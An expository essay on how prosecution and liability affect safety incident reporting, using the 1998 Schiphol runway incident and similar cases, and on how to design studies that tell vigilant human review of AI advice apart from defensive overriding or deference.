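The best-documented case of prosecution affecting incident reports began in fog at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 10 December 1998. A truck was waiting to tow a KLM Boeing 747 across a runway. According to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024), an assistant controller was wrong about which side of the runway the truck was on and pressed the wrong button for the stop lights. In the confusion that followed, both sets of lights ended up off. The controller thought the truck had already crossed, when it had not yet started, and cleared a Delta Air Lines plane to take off. The Delta pilots saw the 747 and abandoned the take-off, the aviation journalist Julian Moxon reported.

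Prosecutors charged two controllers and the assistant. A court convicted all three but did not punish them. Their employer, the Dutch air traffic control agency LVNL, was furious because it thought prosecutors should have charged the agency, which had trained the staff, designed the procedure and put the buttons together. The number of serious incidents LVNL reported about itself then fell by roughly half. LVNL's safety manager recalled controllers saying, "I'm not going to write myself a ticket."

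The controllers' own explanation for the fall is more plausible than the possibility that they had become more careful, because three convictions without a penalty are unlikely to have halved the number of serious incidents. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, also reported that a safety official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had not seen a similar fall across Europe, which makes a general decline in incidents a less likely explanation.

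The case has weaknesses as evidence. The figures come from an agency that opposed the prosecution, and no independent researcher seems to have counted how many incidents went unreported. The sources also disagree about timing, with FlightGlobal linking the fall to the prosecution in 2000 and LVNL (2024) linking it to the convictions in 2002. LVNL adds that this remains one of the few cases in which an air traffic agency could show the effect with numbers.

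The prosecutor, Astrid Nienhuis, said instead that LVNL had been trying to keep the police and courts away from its mistakes, and that the case was a solid start for just culture in the Netherlands. The threat of prosecution may have pushed the agency to negotiate. Under the arrangements that followed, the state does not prosecute an unintentional breach that it learns about from a mandatory report, unless there was gross negligence or intent. Prosecutors cannot use a report as evidence against the person who made it. They also meet the industry four times a year to discuss individual cases. LVNL says that its staff now report very well and that no prosecution in civil, commercial aviation has begun for more than ten years, but it gives no figures for the recovery in reports.

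### Chilling effects elsewhere

The rest of the evidence from aviation is mostly anecdote. A Japanese court convicted two controllers over a 2001 near-collision between two Japan Airlines planes and gave them suspended prison sentences. Organisations representing pilots and controllers objected that neither had intended any wrong, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). Swiss prosecutors later won convictions against three controllers within a year, one of them over an incident at Zurich in which nobody was hurt. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Criminalizing Accidents and Incidents Threatens Aviation Safety* warns that such cases can have a "chilling effect" on safety information. The fear is reasonable, but the organisation gives no count of reports before and after the convictions.

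An increase in reports does not prove that just culture works either. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) counted just over 200,000 reports in the European database in 2015, when the regulation took effect, and 291,458 in 2019. Much of the rise could be due to growth in air traffic over the same period, or to the regulation's requirement that organisations set up reporting systems, which some had lacked. The Commission notes that the just culture rules were among the harder parts of the regulation to apply.

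Improving AI systems requires the same kind of information. A doctor who nearly followed a wrong recommendation may be the only person who knows that the software performs poorly on scans from a particular machine. If her report could be used in a claim against her, she might correct the diagnosis without reporting the problem, and the next hospital would have to discover it on its own. The operators at Three Mile Island suffered because a warning from Davis-Besse never reached them.

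### When extra caution helps

A decision made for defensive reasons can still be right. Suppose an AI flags a possible bleed on a brain scan that looks normal to the radiologist. A second scan would cost $500, and missing a bleed would cost the patient $200,000. If there is a 2% chance that the AI is right, skipping the second scan would cost the patient $4,000 on average, so the scan is worth ordering even if the radiologist only wants to avoid a lawsuit. If the chance is 0.1%, the average cost is $200 and the scan is not worth ordering.

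Likewise, a lawyer who reads all 60 cases cited in her brief because she fears a fine has done what her client would want. The students in Skitka's flight simulator who made fewer errors when they had to justify their accuracy may also have been protecting themselves.

Extra care does seem to protect doctors from malpractice claims. In 2015 Anupam Jena and colleagues reported that Florida doctors who spent more on their hospital patients were less likely to face a claim the following year. The extra tests may have prevented mistakes, or persuaded patients and lawyers that the doctor had done everything possible. The study measured claims but not errors, so it cannot separate these explanations. The military study points towards the second, but its soldiers were mostly healthy, and extra tests might find more among elderly hospital patients.

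Some defensive acts are harder to justify. Hiding a mistake helps only the person who made it, and a clinician who follows advice she believes is wrong leaves the patient worse off if she is right. Escalation is somewhere in between. A manager may catch errors that a junior reviewer missed, but if the reviewer escalates all 200 of her cases, the manager will have as little time for each as the reviewer had.

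### Separating vigilance from defensiveness

A researcher who wants to know whether liability makes overseers better has to measure, in the same study, both how many of the AI's errors they catch and how much of its correct advice they reject. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 cases and the AI is wrong in 50 of them. The table shows three ways a new liability rule might change her record.

| | AI errors caught (of 50) | Correct advice rejected (of 950) | Wrong decisions in total |
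|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| She checks more carefully | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| She overrides whenever in doubt | 40 | 100 | 110 |
| She follows the AI to be safe | 10 | 2 | 42 |

A study that counted only the errors a reviewer caught would show the same improvement in the second and third rows, although one reviewer now makes fewer mistakes and the other makes nearly four times as many. The researcher should also count escalations, because a reviewer who sends every case to her manager can have a perfect record. If missing an error does much more damage than rejecting good advice, missed errors should count for more in the total.

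The X-ray study by Bernstein and colleagues already measured both kinds of error on the same images. A better version would include many more radiologists and randomly assign some of them to face a real penalty for mistakes. Radiologists could also record a private opinion, which nobody else would see, before each official one. If a radiologist privately wrote "cancer" but officially agreed with the AI that the image was normal, that would show defensiveness much more clearly than any average could. Recording the time she spent looking at the image separately from the time she spent writing notes would help detect paperwork that replaces checking.

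Researchers could also return to military hospitals, where the same radiologists use the same software on soldiers, who cannot sue the military for negligent treatment, and on soldiers' families, who can. If the threat of a lawsuit makes radiologists defer to AI, they should dismiss fewer of its false alarms when the patient is a family member. The legal difference between the two groups has been smaller since 2019, when soldiers became able to claim compensation from the military, though not in court.

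Testing whether overseers hide mistakes needs a different design, because nobody knows how many real incidents go unreported. A Eurocontrol official once guessed that controllers left more than ten incidents unreported for every one they reported, according to FlightGlobal. In a simulator, researchers could create a known number of incidents. They could tell half of the controllers that a prosecutor might see their reports and the other half that the law protected them, then compare how many incidents each group reported.
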